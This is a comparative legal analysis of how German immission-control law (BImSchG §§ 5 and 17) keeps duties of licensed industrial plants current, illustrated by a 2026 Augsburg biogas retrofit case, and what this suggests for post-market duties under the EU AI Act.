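# German rules for updating the duties of licensed plants (BImSchG §§ 5 and 17) as a model for AI regulation

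## How German law keeps a licensed plant's duties open to change

The Federal Immission Control Act (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, BImSchG) of 1974 is Germany's main statute on air pollution, noise, vibration and similar effects of industrial plants. *Immission* is the German term for pollution, noise or a similar effect as it reaches people and the environment, as distinct from an emission, which is what leaves the plant. Running a steelworks, a chemical plant or a large waste incinerator requires a licence under the Act, and the licence normally has no end date. The plant may run for decades, while filters improve and toxicologists learn more about its emissions. To account for this, § 5 gives operators duties that grow stricter as technology advances, and § 17 allows the authority to order changes to a plant that is already licensed.

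Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. A developer tests and releases a model, and people keep using it while researchers discover new risks and better safeguards. The German rules, which have fifty years of practice behind them, are one way to determine what the holder of an old approval must do when new knowledge emerges.

### What a licence does

The Act's purpose is to protect people, animals, plants, soil, water, the atmosphere, the climate and property against harmful environmental effects, and to prevent such effects from arising (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, 2026, in the edition by the state inspectorate Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg). The Act defines harmful environmental effects as Immissionen whose nature, extent or duration can cause dangers, significant disadvantages or significant nuisances to the public or the neighbourhood.

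A plant needs a licence only if its design or operation makes it especially likely to cause such effects. The federal government lists the types of plant that need one in an ordinance, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. The Act does not cover nuclear risks, which fall under separate legislation. The larger licensed plants also come under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, which covers about 13,000 installations in Germany, including livestock farms, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026), the environment committee's report on the latest reform of the Act.

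The authority must grant the licence if it is certain that the operator will meet the duties in § 5 and in the ordinances under the Act, and if no other public law prevents it. The licence replaces most other permits the plant needs, including the building permit. Once nobody can challenge the licence, neighbours lose the ordinary private-law claim to have the plant shut. They can still demand protective measures, or damages where such measures are not technically or economically feasible.

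All this gives the operator a strong position. German lawyers use the term *Bestandsschutz* (protection of existing plants) for the extent to which a licence protects its holder from later requirements. An operator who wants to alter the plant substantially must apply again under § 16, and the authority examines the change by current standards. The difficult case is the operator who alters nothing while knowledge and technology advance.

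### Four duties that last as long as the plant

§ 5(1) applies to how operators build and run their plants. The City of Erlangen tells the public in *Immission control; issuing orders* (Stadt Erlangen, 2026) that the basic obligations still apply after the operator has built and commissioned the plant, and that the authority can enforce them through orders.

The first duty in the list is *protection*. Operators must build and run the plant so that it cannot cause harmful environmental effects or other dangers, significant disadvantages or significant nuisances. The wording contains no exception for cost. Compliance depends on how the plant affects people and places, whatever equipment it uses.

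The duty of *precaution* applies even below that threshold. Operators must guard against harmful effects in advance, in particular through measures that match the *Stand der Technik*, the technical standard defined below. An authority can require precaution without proof that a particular plant has made anyone ill, which is useful for pollutants that travel far and mix with pollutants from other sources. German courts let neighbours sue over the duty of protection but generally not over precaution, so enforcing precaution is mostly left to the authorities.

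The remaining duties concern waste and energy. Operators must avoid waste, recover what they cannot avoid and dispose properly of what they cannot recover. The law does not require them to avoid waste where that is technically impossible or unreasonable, and it prohibits avoidance that would harm the environment more than recovery would. Operators must also use energy sparingly and efficiently. Under a later paragraph of § 5, they must ensure that the site does not endanger the neighbourhood after production stops.

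The law makes a large exception for plants that take part in greenhouse gas emissions trading. Under § 5(2), the authority cannot set its own limits on those gases except to prevent harmful effects in the plant's surroundings. Lawmakers left the rest to the carbon price. The same plant can therefore be subject to a changing technical standard for some emissions and a carbon price for others.

The Bundestag reformed the Act in 2026 but did not change § 5(1). According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Updated Industrial Emissions Directive*, the reform added § 65, which makes operators of plants under the Directive liable for damages if they injure another person's health by breaching certain duties, including those of protection and precaution.

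### The Stand der Technik

The duties in § 5 change over time mostly through the term Stand der Technik. § 3(6) defines it as the level of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods at which a measure's practical suitability appears assured. The measure may limit emissions, keep the plant safe, deal with waste or otherwise reduce effects on the environment, and the aim is a generally high level of protection for the environment as a whole. Since October 2026, that aim has expressly included human health and climate protection. City authorities and translators usually render the term as "state of the art", but EU law uses that phrase differently, so the German is worth keeping.

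The word "advanced" in the definition means that a process a few plants run successfully can set the standard long before their competitors adopt it. The definition also requires "practical suitability", which excludes methods that have worked only in the laboratory. The Act has a separate category, *Zukunftstechniken* (emerging techniques), for new methods that could do better than the existing Stand der Technik if companies used them commercially. An operator does not breach the duty of precaution by failing to install one.

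Cost enters through the annex to the Act. It has thirteen criteria for finding the Stand der Technik, among them:

- comparable processes that operators have tried successfully in practice;
- advances in technology and scientific knowledge;
- the nature, effects and quantity of the emissions;
- the time an industry needs to introduce a better technique;
- the need to prevent accidents.

Whoever applies these criteria must weigh the cost of possible measures against their benefit for plants of a particular type. The operator of a cement works with thin margins therefore cannot argue that a lower standard applies to it than to other cement works. The authority considers the individual plant's circumstances only later, when it decides whether to issue an order.

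German statutes contain about forty formulas of this sort, according to legal literature cited by the DVGW, the technical association of the gas and water industry. The DVGW credits the Federal Constitutional Court with putting them in order in its Kalkar decision of 8 August 1978. The case concerned the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor that had received its first partial construction permit in 1972. The Atomic Energy Act required applicants to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" (translation from University of Texas School of Law, *Kalkar Case 1*, 1978). A lower court doubted whether parliament could leave so much to the executive. In upholding the provision, the Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of technical standard.

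| Standard | What decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | The prevailing view among practitioners | Officials and judges can establish it fairly easily, but it trails behind technical development |
| Stand der Technik (used in the BImSchG) | What advanced processes can achieve in practice, even if most practitioners have not adopted them | The standard sits at the front of technical development, and officials must enter into disputes between experts |
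| State of science and technology (used in nuclear law) | What the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | If engineers cannot yet provide the necessary precaution, the authority must refuse the licence |

The upper two levels differ when a danger is known but cannot yet be adequately controlled. A reactor cannot be licensed in that case. A chemical plant's duty of precaution requires only what advanced processes can already achieve, though the separate duty of protection still applies and can prevent the plant from being licensed.

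In Kalkar, the court also gave the general justification for open wording. A statute that fixed each technical requirement would need constant amendment and would tend to keep safety at the level that applied when parliament passed it. The court described the open formula as a means of "dynamic" protection of fundamental rights. The drawback is uncertainty, because neither the operator nor the neighbour can find the actual requirement in the statute, and somebody has to establish it for each type of plant.

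### Why an old licence is no answer to a new standard

A German plant licence permits the operator to build and run the plant, and it contains a binding finding that the plant, as described in the application, complies with the law. If that finding also held for the future, the operator could answer every later demand by showing the licence.

The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for such disputes, held on 30 April 2009 (case 7 C 14.08) that the authority's finding certifies compliance on the day of its decision and does not extend to later changes of fact or law. The court relied on that judgment on 19 December 2023, in a case about wind turbines whose headnotes appear in the legal database Omnilex (2023). It held that a licence under the BImSchG does not generally prevent a nature conservation authority from later issuing orders to enforce species protection, and it described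 operators' duties as "dynamic".

According to the same headnotes, the conservation authority cannot use its power to issue orders to override the effects of the licence or the rules on cancelling it. If the facts and the law are unchanged, an authority that has changed its mind cannot use an order to take back what it granted.

The duties in § 5 are dynamic in the sense that their content changes with knowledge and technology, without the need for a new licence. An operator may install a filter that meets the Stand der Technik, maintain it perfectly for twenty-five years and still end up in breach of the duty of precaution. But the operator can learn very little from the statute alone about which filter to buy. Somebody has to turn the general duty into a figure and a deadline, and § 17 provides the means to do this for a single plant.

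### How the authority orders a change

The legal publisher Haufe reproduces § 17 as it stood before the 2026 reform, and most of that wording still applies. The Bundestag committee's version of the reform, dated 8 July 2026, amends the paragraphs specific to plants under the Industrial Emissions Directive and one on financial security. It leaves paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 3a unchanged, along with § 21 on revocation. The Bundestag passed the act the next day, and according to Gleiss Lutz it generally took effect on 21 October 2026.

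Under § 17(1), after granting a licence, the authority *may* issue orders to make the operator fulfil any duty under the Act or its ordinances. It *should* do so if it finds that the public or the neighbourhood is not sufficiently protected against harmful effects, dangers, or significant disadvantages or nuisances. Both verbs have settled meanings in German administrative law. "May" gives the authority a choice, which it must exercise on proper grounds, and "should" means that it must act unless the case is unusual. An authority can therefore give other plants priority over one that is outdated but harmless, but it has very little discretion to delay when neighbours are at risk.

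**Public notice (paragraph 1a).** For plants under the Directive, the authority must publish a draft before it issues certain orders, chiefly those that set new emission limits. People whose interests the order affects can object, as can associations that meet the conditions of the Environmental Appeals Act. The 2026 reform extended this requirement to more orders.

Under § 17(2), the authority may not issue a disproportionate order, above all one whose cost to the operator is out of proportion to the result. It must consider the nature, quantity and danger of the emissions and of the Immissionen they cause, as well as the plant's useful life and special technical features. For example, if two identical kilns emit the same dust, an order to install a new filter may be lawful for one with twenty years left to run but unlawful for one that will close next year. The test also covers orders that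 protect neighbours, but few costs will seem excessive when the neighbours' health is in danger.

Cost helps set the standard for a type of plant in the annex, and here it also determines whether and when a particular plant must catch up. An old plant can therefore stay below the *Stand der Technik* for years while no authority has the power to order an upgrade. *Bestandsschutz* still gives operators a claim to proportionate treatment, but not a right to be left alone.

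Where a federal ordinance sets exhaustive precautionary requirements, § 17(3) bars the authority from ordering further precautions, so the operator can plan by the ordinance. This restriction does not apply to the duty of protection. An operator that complies with every figure in the ordinance can therefore still face an order if the neighbours are in danger.

**The operator's own plan (paragraph 3a).** The authority should refrain from issuing orders if the operator submits a plan of technical measures, at its own plants or someone else's, that would cut total emissions by more than the orders could achieve at all the plants involved. A company with an old boiler and a newer one might then spend its money on whichever one gives the larger sulphur reduction per euro. The plan may only trade off emissions of the same substances or of substances with comparable effects. The operator cannot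 use this option for reductions that an earlier order or a licence condition already requires, or where neighbours need protection. The authority must issue an order making the plan binding.

Some orders require a substantial change to the plant. Under § 17(4), the operator needs a change licence under § 16 for such a change unless the order conclusively specifies how to carry it out.

An operator who ignores an order risks a fine. The authority can also prohibit operation, according to BayernPortal (2026), the Bavarian state's information service.

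### When an order would be disproportionate

Paragraph 2 does not simply end with the operator's victory. If proportionality rules out an order, the authority should revoke the licence, in whole or in part, provided that one of three grounds in § 21(1) applies:

- New facts have come up since the licence, the authority would be entitled to refuse it today, and leaving it in force would endanger the public interest.
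- The law has changed so that the authority could now refuse the licence, and leaving it in force would endanger the public interest. This ground is available only so far as the operator has not yet made use of the licence.
- Revocation is necessary to prevent or remove serious harm to the common good.

These three conditions are hard to meet. The limit in the second matters most for existing industry, because a change in the law alone is not enough to take away a running plant's licence. A plant that only lags behind in precaution will usually meet none of the three, so it can keep operating.

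If the authority revokes a licence on these grounds, it must also, on application, compensate the operator for the financial loss suffered through relying on the licence, so far as that reliance deserves protection. The compensation cannot exceed what the licence's continued existence was worth to the operator. If the two sides cannot agree, the civil courts decide. § 17 provides no compensation for an order.

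The Act thus uses proportionality to decide who pays for progress. Operators pay for improvements they can reasonably make, as part of the cost of running a hazardous plant. When the public needs a plant closed and no reasonable improvement would be enough, the public compensates the operator for losses from relying on the licence. This is fair to investors who built in good faith, but it also gives an authority with a small budget a reason to hesitate before revoking a licence.

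### Two routes for a new standard

A new standard can apply to an existing plant through an ordinance or an administrative regulation, and the choice greatly affects how quickly the standard takes effect for operators.

The federal government issues ordinances under § 7 with the Bundesrat's consent, after hearing the interested parties. An ordinance can contain emission limits, technical requirements and measurement duties. It directly binds all operators of the plants it covers, including those whose licences set weaker requirements, so authorities do not have to issue an order to each plant. The drafters address hardship for the whole class of plants at once through transition periods. When setting these periods, they must consider much the same factors as an authority does under § 17(2): the nature, quantity and danger of the emissions, and the useful life and technical features of the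 plants. Germany regulates large combustion plants and waste incinerators in this way.

An administrative regulation under § 48 is an instruction to the authorities on what to require of plants. The best-known example is the TA Luft, the federal regulation on air quality, last revised in 2021, which sets out the Stand der Technik for many types of plant. Courts largely follow it, but it places no duty on operators. When the government tightens a limit in the TA Luft, a plant whose licence has an older, looser limit may keep using that limit until the authority issues an order under § 17. The authority must check that the order is proportionate for that plant, and the operator can challenge it in court, as a biogas operator did in VG Augsburg's *Anfechtungsklage gegen immissionsschutzrechtliche nachträgliche Anordnungen* (2026).

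EU standards reach German plants through both ordinances and administrative regulations. The European Commission issues *BAT conclusions*, decisions that state the best available techniques for an industry and the emission ranges they achieve. Within a year of new conclusions on a plant's main activity, the German government must review the relevant ordinance or administrative regulation and adapt it if necessary. If the standard is in an ordinance, existing plants then face a deadline that applies to the whole industry, whereas if it is in the TA Luft, officials must deal with each plant separately.

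## A retrofit order in court, and two reforms of the power

The digesters of a biogas plant keep producing methane even when the engines that burn it break down. The operator then has to burn off the surplus in a flare before it escapes through the pressure relief valves. At one plant in Bavaria, an employee had to light that flare by hand. The district office used § 17 to require an automatic one. The operator sued, and the Augsburg Administrative Court upheld the order on 11 May 2026 (case Au 9 K 25.85). The case lets us trace a new standard from its publication to a deadline at a single plant.

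### From licence to deadline

When the standard changed, the plant had a licence that nobody could challenge any more. These are the main dates in the judgment of VG Augsburg:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2014 | The district office licenses the plant |
| 6 November 2018 | The district office licenses a substantial change to it |
| 20 December 2018 | Date of TRAS 120, a technical rule on the safety of biogas plants |
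| 1 December 2021 | The revised TA Luft takes effect |
| 27 August 2024 | The district office hears the operator on the planned order |
| 12 December 2024 | The district office issues the order |
| 13 January 2025 | The operator sues |
| 11 May 2026 | The court rejects what is left of the claim |
| 1 December 2026 | Deadline for the automatic flare |

The order covered two sets of rules. The first, an ordinance on medium-sized combustion plants, already bound the operator directly, and the district office repeated its requirements only for legal certainty and to replace outdated licence conditions. The second, the TA Luft, is an administrative regulation, so it could bind the operator only through the order. Its 2021 version requires a flare to have automatic ignition and monitoring equipment and to start by itself when needed.

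The operator argued that its plant was already safe. At full load, its four engines could burn all the gas the plant produced. If they failed, the plant could store 3,207 cubic metres of gas, and an employee could light the flare within ten minutes. The flare burned up to 400 cubic metres an hour, so the storage, if empty, could hold as much gas as the flare could burn in about eight hours. The operator also argued that the TA Luft and TRAS 120 described the state of safety technology but were not binding, and that the authority had to judge each plant individually.

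The argument has some force on these figures, since ten minutes is short compared with eight hours. The district office replied that a person has to start a manual flare, watch it, notice if the flame goes out and relight it.

### Why the operator lost

The court did not examine whether ten minutes was fast enough. Courts can normally review in full what the Stand der Technik requires, but they treat the TA Luft as binding where it specifies those requirements. The Federal Administrative Court's reason is that the government uses scientific and technical expertise to draw up the regulation and consults scientists, affected parties, industry and the state authorities. A court may depart from the TA Luft only when established scientific findings have removed the factual basis of the regulation's assessments. The operator presented no such findings. It only disputed that the rules were binding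 and proposed its own solution.

An operator can therefore win by proving that the standard is out of date, but is unlikely to win by proving that its plant is safe without meeting it. There is an exception for atypical plants, but the district office's experts saw nothing atypical in this one.

TRAS 120 permits other solutions if the operator proves that they are equally safe. The court held that the storage, the engines and flaring the gas manually were at most organisational measures. It defined safety equipment as using the plant's own technology to detect, prevent or control a malfunction, or to limit its effects. The label "organisational" is a little odd for engines and gas storage, which are hardware, but it fits better if the court objected that the operator's plan depended on an employee to light the flare.

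The operator lost on a second point for the same reasons. The plant already had over- and underpressure valves, but it must now also raise an alarm and record the event whenever one responds, and the operator must keep the records for five years.

The court reasoned in two sentences that the order's cost could not be out of proportion to its benefit, because the order matched the TA Luft and TRAS 120, and that it merely brought the plant up to the current standard. The judgment doesn't give the price of the new flare or estimate how much methane it would keep out of the air. The government had in effect already weighed cost against benefit when it wrote the TA Luft, although § 17(2) reads as though the authority must do this for each plant. Under *Entwurf TA Luft*, a draft of the regulation, authorities should likewise order an upgrade wherever a plant falls short of the precautionary requirements,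 though expensive measures may be disproportionate if the plant exceeds an emission value only slightly.

The court also warned that if the order had been disproportionate, the result would have been full or partial revocation of the licence, not the milder measures the operator preferred. The decision did not depend on this remark, and a manual flare alone might well not meet the narrow grounds for revocation in § 21.

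### What the lawsuit did change

The operator had attacked more of the order than the flare and the valves, and most of the rest fell away at the hearing:

- The district office withdrew a general instruction to use energy efficiently, which the operator had called too vague to follow.
- It also withdrew a demand for an expert's confirmation of older safety requirements, which a report from 2015 had already settled.
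- It clarified an order on security cameras. The operator had proposed the cameras itself but objected to storing every motion alert.
- The operator promised to monitor the space between the gas membranes for leaks.

The order thus lost its vague and outdated items but kept those explicitly set out in the TA Luft. An authority is more likely to lose in court when it writes its own requirements than when it copies them from a federal regulation.

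### Five years from standard to deadline

The deadline for the flare falls exactly five years after the revised TA Luft took effect. The government planned this delay, since the TA Luft sets 1 December 2026 as the general date by which old plants must meet the new requirements. The district office waited three years to issue the order, which left the operator just under two, although the office pointed out that an information letter had gone out in 2022. The lawsuit took sixteen months and did not change the deadline.

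The operator had asked for three more years, until December 2029. The TA Luft sets that date only for the membranes of gas stores and digesters in old plants.

The delay is longer if it is counted from TRAS 120, which according to the court also required automatic ignition. The deadline was almost eight years after that first written standard. The district office had licensed the last substantial change to the plant only six weeks before the date of TRAS 120. If it had licensed the change after that date, it would have applied the rule as part of the licensing.

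This is one first-instance judgment, and other authorities may work faster. But the 2026 date applied to old plants across Germany wherever the TA Luft set no special deadline, so five years was the normal maximum.

### The 1985 reform: from what operators can afford to what is proportionate

The district office would have had a harder time under the original Act of 1974, which did not let an authority order an improvement if the facts known to it indicated that the measure was not economically justifiable for the operator and for plants of that type. The authority also could not demand anything beyond the Stand der Technik.

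The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes (Anlagensanierung)* (1984), a reform bill, explains why authorities had made little use of the power. Retrofitting an old plant usually costs much more than equipping a new one the same way, so operators could plausibly claim that an order would put them in economic difficulty. Officials found such claims hard to check. Legally, hardship for one company was not enough to prevent an order if other plants of its type could bear the cost, but comparable plants were also hard to find. Authorities therefore often dropped the demand or settled for minor improvements that the operator offered.

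The authority could revoke a licence, but it had to pay compensation if it did, and it rarely used this power. Some old plants kept running even though they endangered health and fell far short of the Stand der Technik.

The Bundesrat wanted to replace the economic test with a single sentence saying that the authority may not issue a disproportionate order. It expected more proceedings but less work overall, because officials would no longer have to study what a company could afford. It also proposed a stronger measure, which would let the authority reserve the right in a licence to revoke it without compensation if, after at least ten years of operation, the plant had fallen considerably behind the Stand der Technik.

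The federal government supported the new test but rejected the reserved right of revocation. It suggested that authorities could instead reserve the right to add conditions during the first five years. It intended this mainly for cases where a better technique was still under trial when the plant was licensed but would probably be ready soon.

In its reply to the Bundesrat, the government also explained how it understood proportionality. The more serious the possible damage, the more an operator may have to spend. An old plant may deserve some leniency because its owner has fewer years left to recover the cost, and a longer deadline can make an expensive measure acceptable. But even a very expensive measure can be proportionate if the plant emits far more than comparable new ones. The government added that general rules raise the cost an operator can reasonably bear, because competitors must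 pay too. The Augsburg court's short treatment of the flare fits this last point.

The wording came from the Bundestag's interior committee, whose *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1985) contains the list of factors still in § 17(2). The governing coalition voted down both kinds of reservation, which it considered unnecessary for environmental protection and harmful to legal certainty. German licences therefore remained permanent, and later improvements still depended on orders and ordinances.

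The parties disagreed about whether the old test had been the problem. The economics committee saw no general need for a stricter law and feared for German companies' competitiveness. The Social Democrats wanted to delete § 17(2) because proportionality applied anyway. They also argued that authorities could have achieved far more with the old wording if they had applied it properly. According to a Green bill that the Bundestag first debated in June 1984, authorities had hardly tried to enforce precaution at old plants through orders.

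The two explanations are compatible, because a test that requires officials to judge a company's finances, when the company holds most of the information, gives cautious officials a good reason not to start. New wording would not help much if a lack of will were the only problem.

The reform also made it easier to enforce the government's 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants. Under the old law, it was unclear whether authorities could enforce the ordinance directly or first had to issue an order that passed the economic test. The Green bill cited doubts about this from the government's expert council on the environment. The reform allowed authorities to shut down a plant, in whole or in part, for as long as it breached a precisely defined duty in an ordinance. Operators could then no longer avoid the ordinance's limits by claiming economic hardship.

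### The 2026 reform: new standards sooner, with a guarantee

The law of 2026, which implements the revised EU Industrial Emissions Directive, came almost four months late. Germany had until 1 July 2026 to implement the directive, as the environmental law organisation ClientEarth noted in its *Stellungnahme* (statement) to the Bundestag.

The new § 12a covers the period between new BAT conclusions and the German rules that implement them. Until now, an authority could license a new plant during this period under German limits that were already out of date. Under § 12a, the authority must apply the BAT conclusions directly. It sets the strictest emission limits within their range that the plant can achieve with the best available techniques, and ignores any weaker, older German limit.

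In return, the operator is guaranteed that when the German ordinance or administrative regulation is updated, any requirements that differ from the plant's limits will not apply to the plant. The resolution that the Bundestag's environment committee recommended with the law describes this as protecting legal certainty and planning, and rules out any later worsening of the licence. The statutory wording is wider because it excludes *differing* requirements, which seems to include looser ones.

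The guarantee departs from the idea that a plant's duties follow the Stand der Technik. If the authority's first decision correctly identifies the strictest achievable limit, the later German rule should add little. But if that decision is too generous, perhaps because nobody in the office has yet worked with the new conclusions, the operator keeps the benefit of the lenient limit. The committee evidently expected difficulties, at least for waste water, where it asked the federal government to help the states set limits in the interim. The guarantee appears to cover only the adaptation to one set of BAT conclusions, so the next set could still lead to stricter duties.

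The changes to § 17 extend these rules to existing plants:

- **Interim orders.** After certain reviews of a licence, or to meet air or water quality standards, an authority may issue an order with new emission limits. Until the German rules have caught up, it must take these limits directly from the BAT conclusions. The guarantee against later changes then applies here as well.
- **Milder limits.** If the normal German limit would be disproportionate for a plant, the authority can set a weaker one within the BAT range. On application, it can even exceed the range if the plant's technical features would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit. Operators can also obtain up to 30 months to test emerging techniques.
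- **Publicity.** If the authority wants to exceed the range on grounds of cost, or to refrain from an order for that reason, it must publish its draft first.

An exception above the BAT range must not cause harmful environmental effects or exceed the maximum limits in the directive.

Under the bill, companies rebuilding their production in a far-reaching industrial transformation could also have up to eight more years to comply with updated BAT conclusions, according to the government's explanation, printed by the Bundesrat (2026). The government wanted to avoid forcing these companies to invest in fossil technology they were about to replace.

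### Who objected, and what they obtained

Industry mainly wanted more exceptions. In its *Stellungnahme*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) called for every exception that the directive permits, because it expected very strict BAT conclusions in future. It also wanted authorities to deduct measurement uncertainty in the plant's favour. In a separate statement, the BDI opposed any direct application of BAT conclusions to existing plants. The chambers of industry and commerce (IHK) proposed a draft definition under which the new limits on environmental performance, which cover matters such as water use, would equal the least strict value in the range.

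The states complained about the burden on their own offices as well as on companies. The Bundesrat (2026) asked for a lean transposition that used all the discretion the directive allowed. It said the bill went unnecessarily beyond EU law in several places, for example on publishing licences online and on damages.

ClientEarth stressed that the directive aims to prevent pollution at its source, before harm occurs. It also reminded the Bundestag that Germany had helped negotiate the directive through the Council of the EU.

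The committee granted some of industry's requests. It extended an exception for local conditions, which had covered only water, to all environmental performance limits. The final text also includes temporary exceptions for crises, which the BDI had said were missing from an earlier draft. The committee did not exempt existing plants from the direct use of BAT conclusions, though this requires an order. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for the law in committee, while the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it.

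Two smaller changes concern the dynamic duties. The government's draft listed the "continuous" reduction of harmful effects as a purpose of the Act, but the committee deleted "continuous". The draft also required authorities to publish a consolidated version of a plant's conditions and later orders where the public needed it. Authorities now have to publish one only if they already have it. Otherwise, neighbours may have to piece together a plant's current duties from the licence and each later order.

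Standards that rise without a new decision by parliament also face some political resistance. An implementing ordinance that reached the Bundesrat (2026) in July cites an agenda agreed in December 2025. One of its aims is to counteract the growth of legal duties as standards develop.

### Evidence of an effect

The committee's resolution credits the directive with a large success, stating that emissions of many pollutants from large industrial plants had fallen by more than half over the previous decade. It does not name the pollutants, give a source, or separate the directive's effect from that of plant closures, changes of fuel or other environmental laws. The figure is consistent with a system that works, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from orders under § 17 and how much from ordinances that bound a whole industry at once.

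The opposition's verdict was much harsher. Four years after the first reform, Fraktion DIE GRÜNEN's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes* (1989) approved of the Act's guiding ideas but found that it had failed in its main aim of preventing damage to health and the environment. Both verdicts come from parties that were promoting a bill.

The Bundesrat's 1984 account deserves more weight on enforcement, because the state governments were admitting that their own authorities rarely used the power. They too had something to gain, namely a stronger power. They described officials who could not verify how a retrofit would affect a company. But that problem did not arise in Augsburg, where the district office could cite a sentence in the TA Luft and did not have to prove what the operator could afford.

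## What the EU AI Act requires after a model is on the market

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also has an open technical standard, duties that continue after approval, and powers to order changes, but it does not use licences. A *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, often judges for itself whether its product complies. For a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider must first complete a *conformity assessment*, in some cases with an outside testing body. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that developers build into many products, need no conformity assessment. Providers therefore have no permit that could protect them from later requirements or that the authorities could revoke.

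National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes this arrangement as hybrid. Providers have extra duties if their model poses *systemic risk*, for example to public security or democratic processes. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it.

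The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

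These are the dates as they now stand:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 on systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers over systems (Article 79) and over general-purpose models (Articles 92 and 93) |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (including Articles 8 and 9) |
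| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### The state of the art in Articles 8 and 55

Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, robustness and other matters, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art" (quoted in Paul and Nandy 2026, *Governance-as-Code*). "Generally acknowledged" sounds like the lowest of the three German levels, which follows the prevailing view among practitioners. A safeguard that two leading developers have used successfully for a year could well qualify as *Stand der Technik*, but would be hard to call generally acknowledged. Courts have not yet ruled on this because Article 8 does not apply until December 2027.

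For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires evaluations under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The wording appears stricter because it omits "generally acknowledged", although a new test may take time to become standardised.

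Article 55 refers to the state of the art only for evaluations. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act does not expressly tie that duty to the best available safeguards. § 5 BImSchG, by contrast, applies the state of the art (Stand der Technik) to the measures that limit harm. Under the AI Act, a provider could therefore use the latest methods to find a risk and then dispute how advanced its countermeasures have to be.

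The Omnibus adds a prohibition that comes closer to the German approach and has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even a system built for other purposes is banned if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers should also respond when users get around the safeguards, according to the recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding on their own.

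### Who gives these words content

For high-risk systems, this is mainly done through *harmonised standards*. The Commission requests them from the European standardisation organisations, private bodies in which industry experts do much of the drafting. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The same organisations revise the standards, but the presumption applies to a revised version only after the Commission has published a new reference. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself.

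German authorities impose the TA Luft on operators, whereas a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A provider may choose another method but must then prove that it is good enough. If the standard falls behind the technology, a provider who follows it keeps the presumption until someone revises the standard or the Commission withdraws the reference to it.

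The Omnibus attributes higher-than-expected compliance costs to late standards. It also instructs the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts drafted the Code for the AI Office, with comments from providers, researchers and civil society groups. The Commission published it in July 2025. Under Article 56, the AI Office should encourage reviews of the Code, particularly as standards emerge.

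The Omnibus reduced the legal effect the Code could have. Previously, the Commission could have approved a code through an implementing act, making it generally valid throughout the EU. Now it assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. According to the recitals, codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, though providers may still use an adequate code to show compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

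### Duties after release

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life, with regular reviews and updates. Article 72 also requires the provider to carry out *post-market monitoring*. The amended Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to see whether the system needs corrective or preventive action (definition reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

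The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans, but the Omnibus removed this power to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems take effect on the later dates.

These duties are dynamic in the German sense only if the state of the art they refer to keeps advancing after a system enters the market. Post-market monitoring must allow the provider to evaluate the system's *continuous* compliance with the requirements, and Article 8 ties those requirements to the state of the art. This could mean that a system that was good enough in 2028 falls short in 2031 because better safeguards have become common. But under EU product law, a product must normally meet the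 rules in force when it enters the market, and the Act does not clearly depart from that principle. German law avoids this doubt because § 5 expressly covers operating a plant as well as building it.

Monitoring also mainly covers experience with the provider's own product. The biogas operator in Augsburg had to replace its manual flare even though the court did not find that the flare had ever failed. An AI provider whose system has caused no trouble could more easily argue that its monitoring gives it no reason to act.

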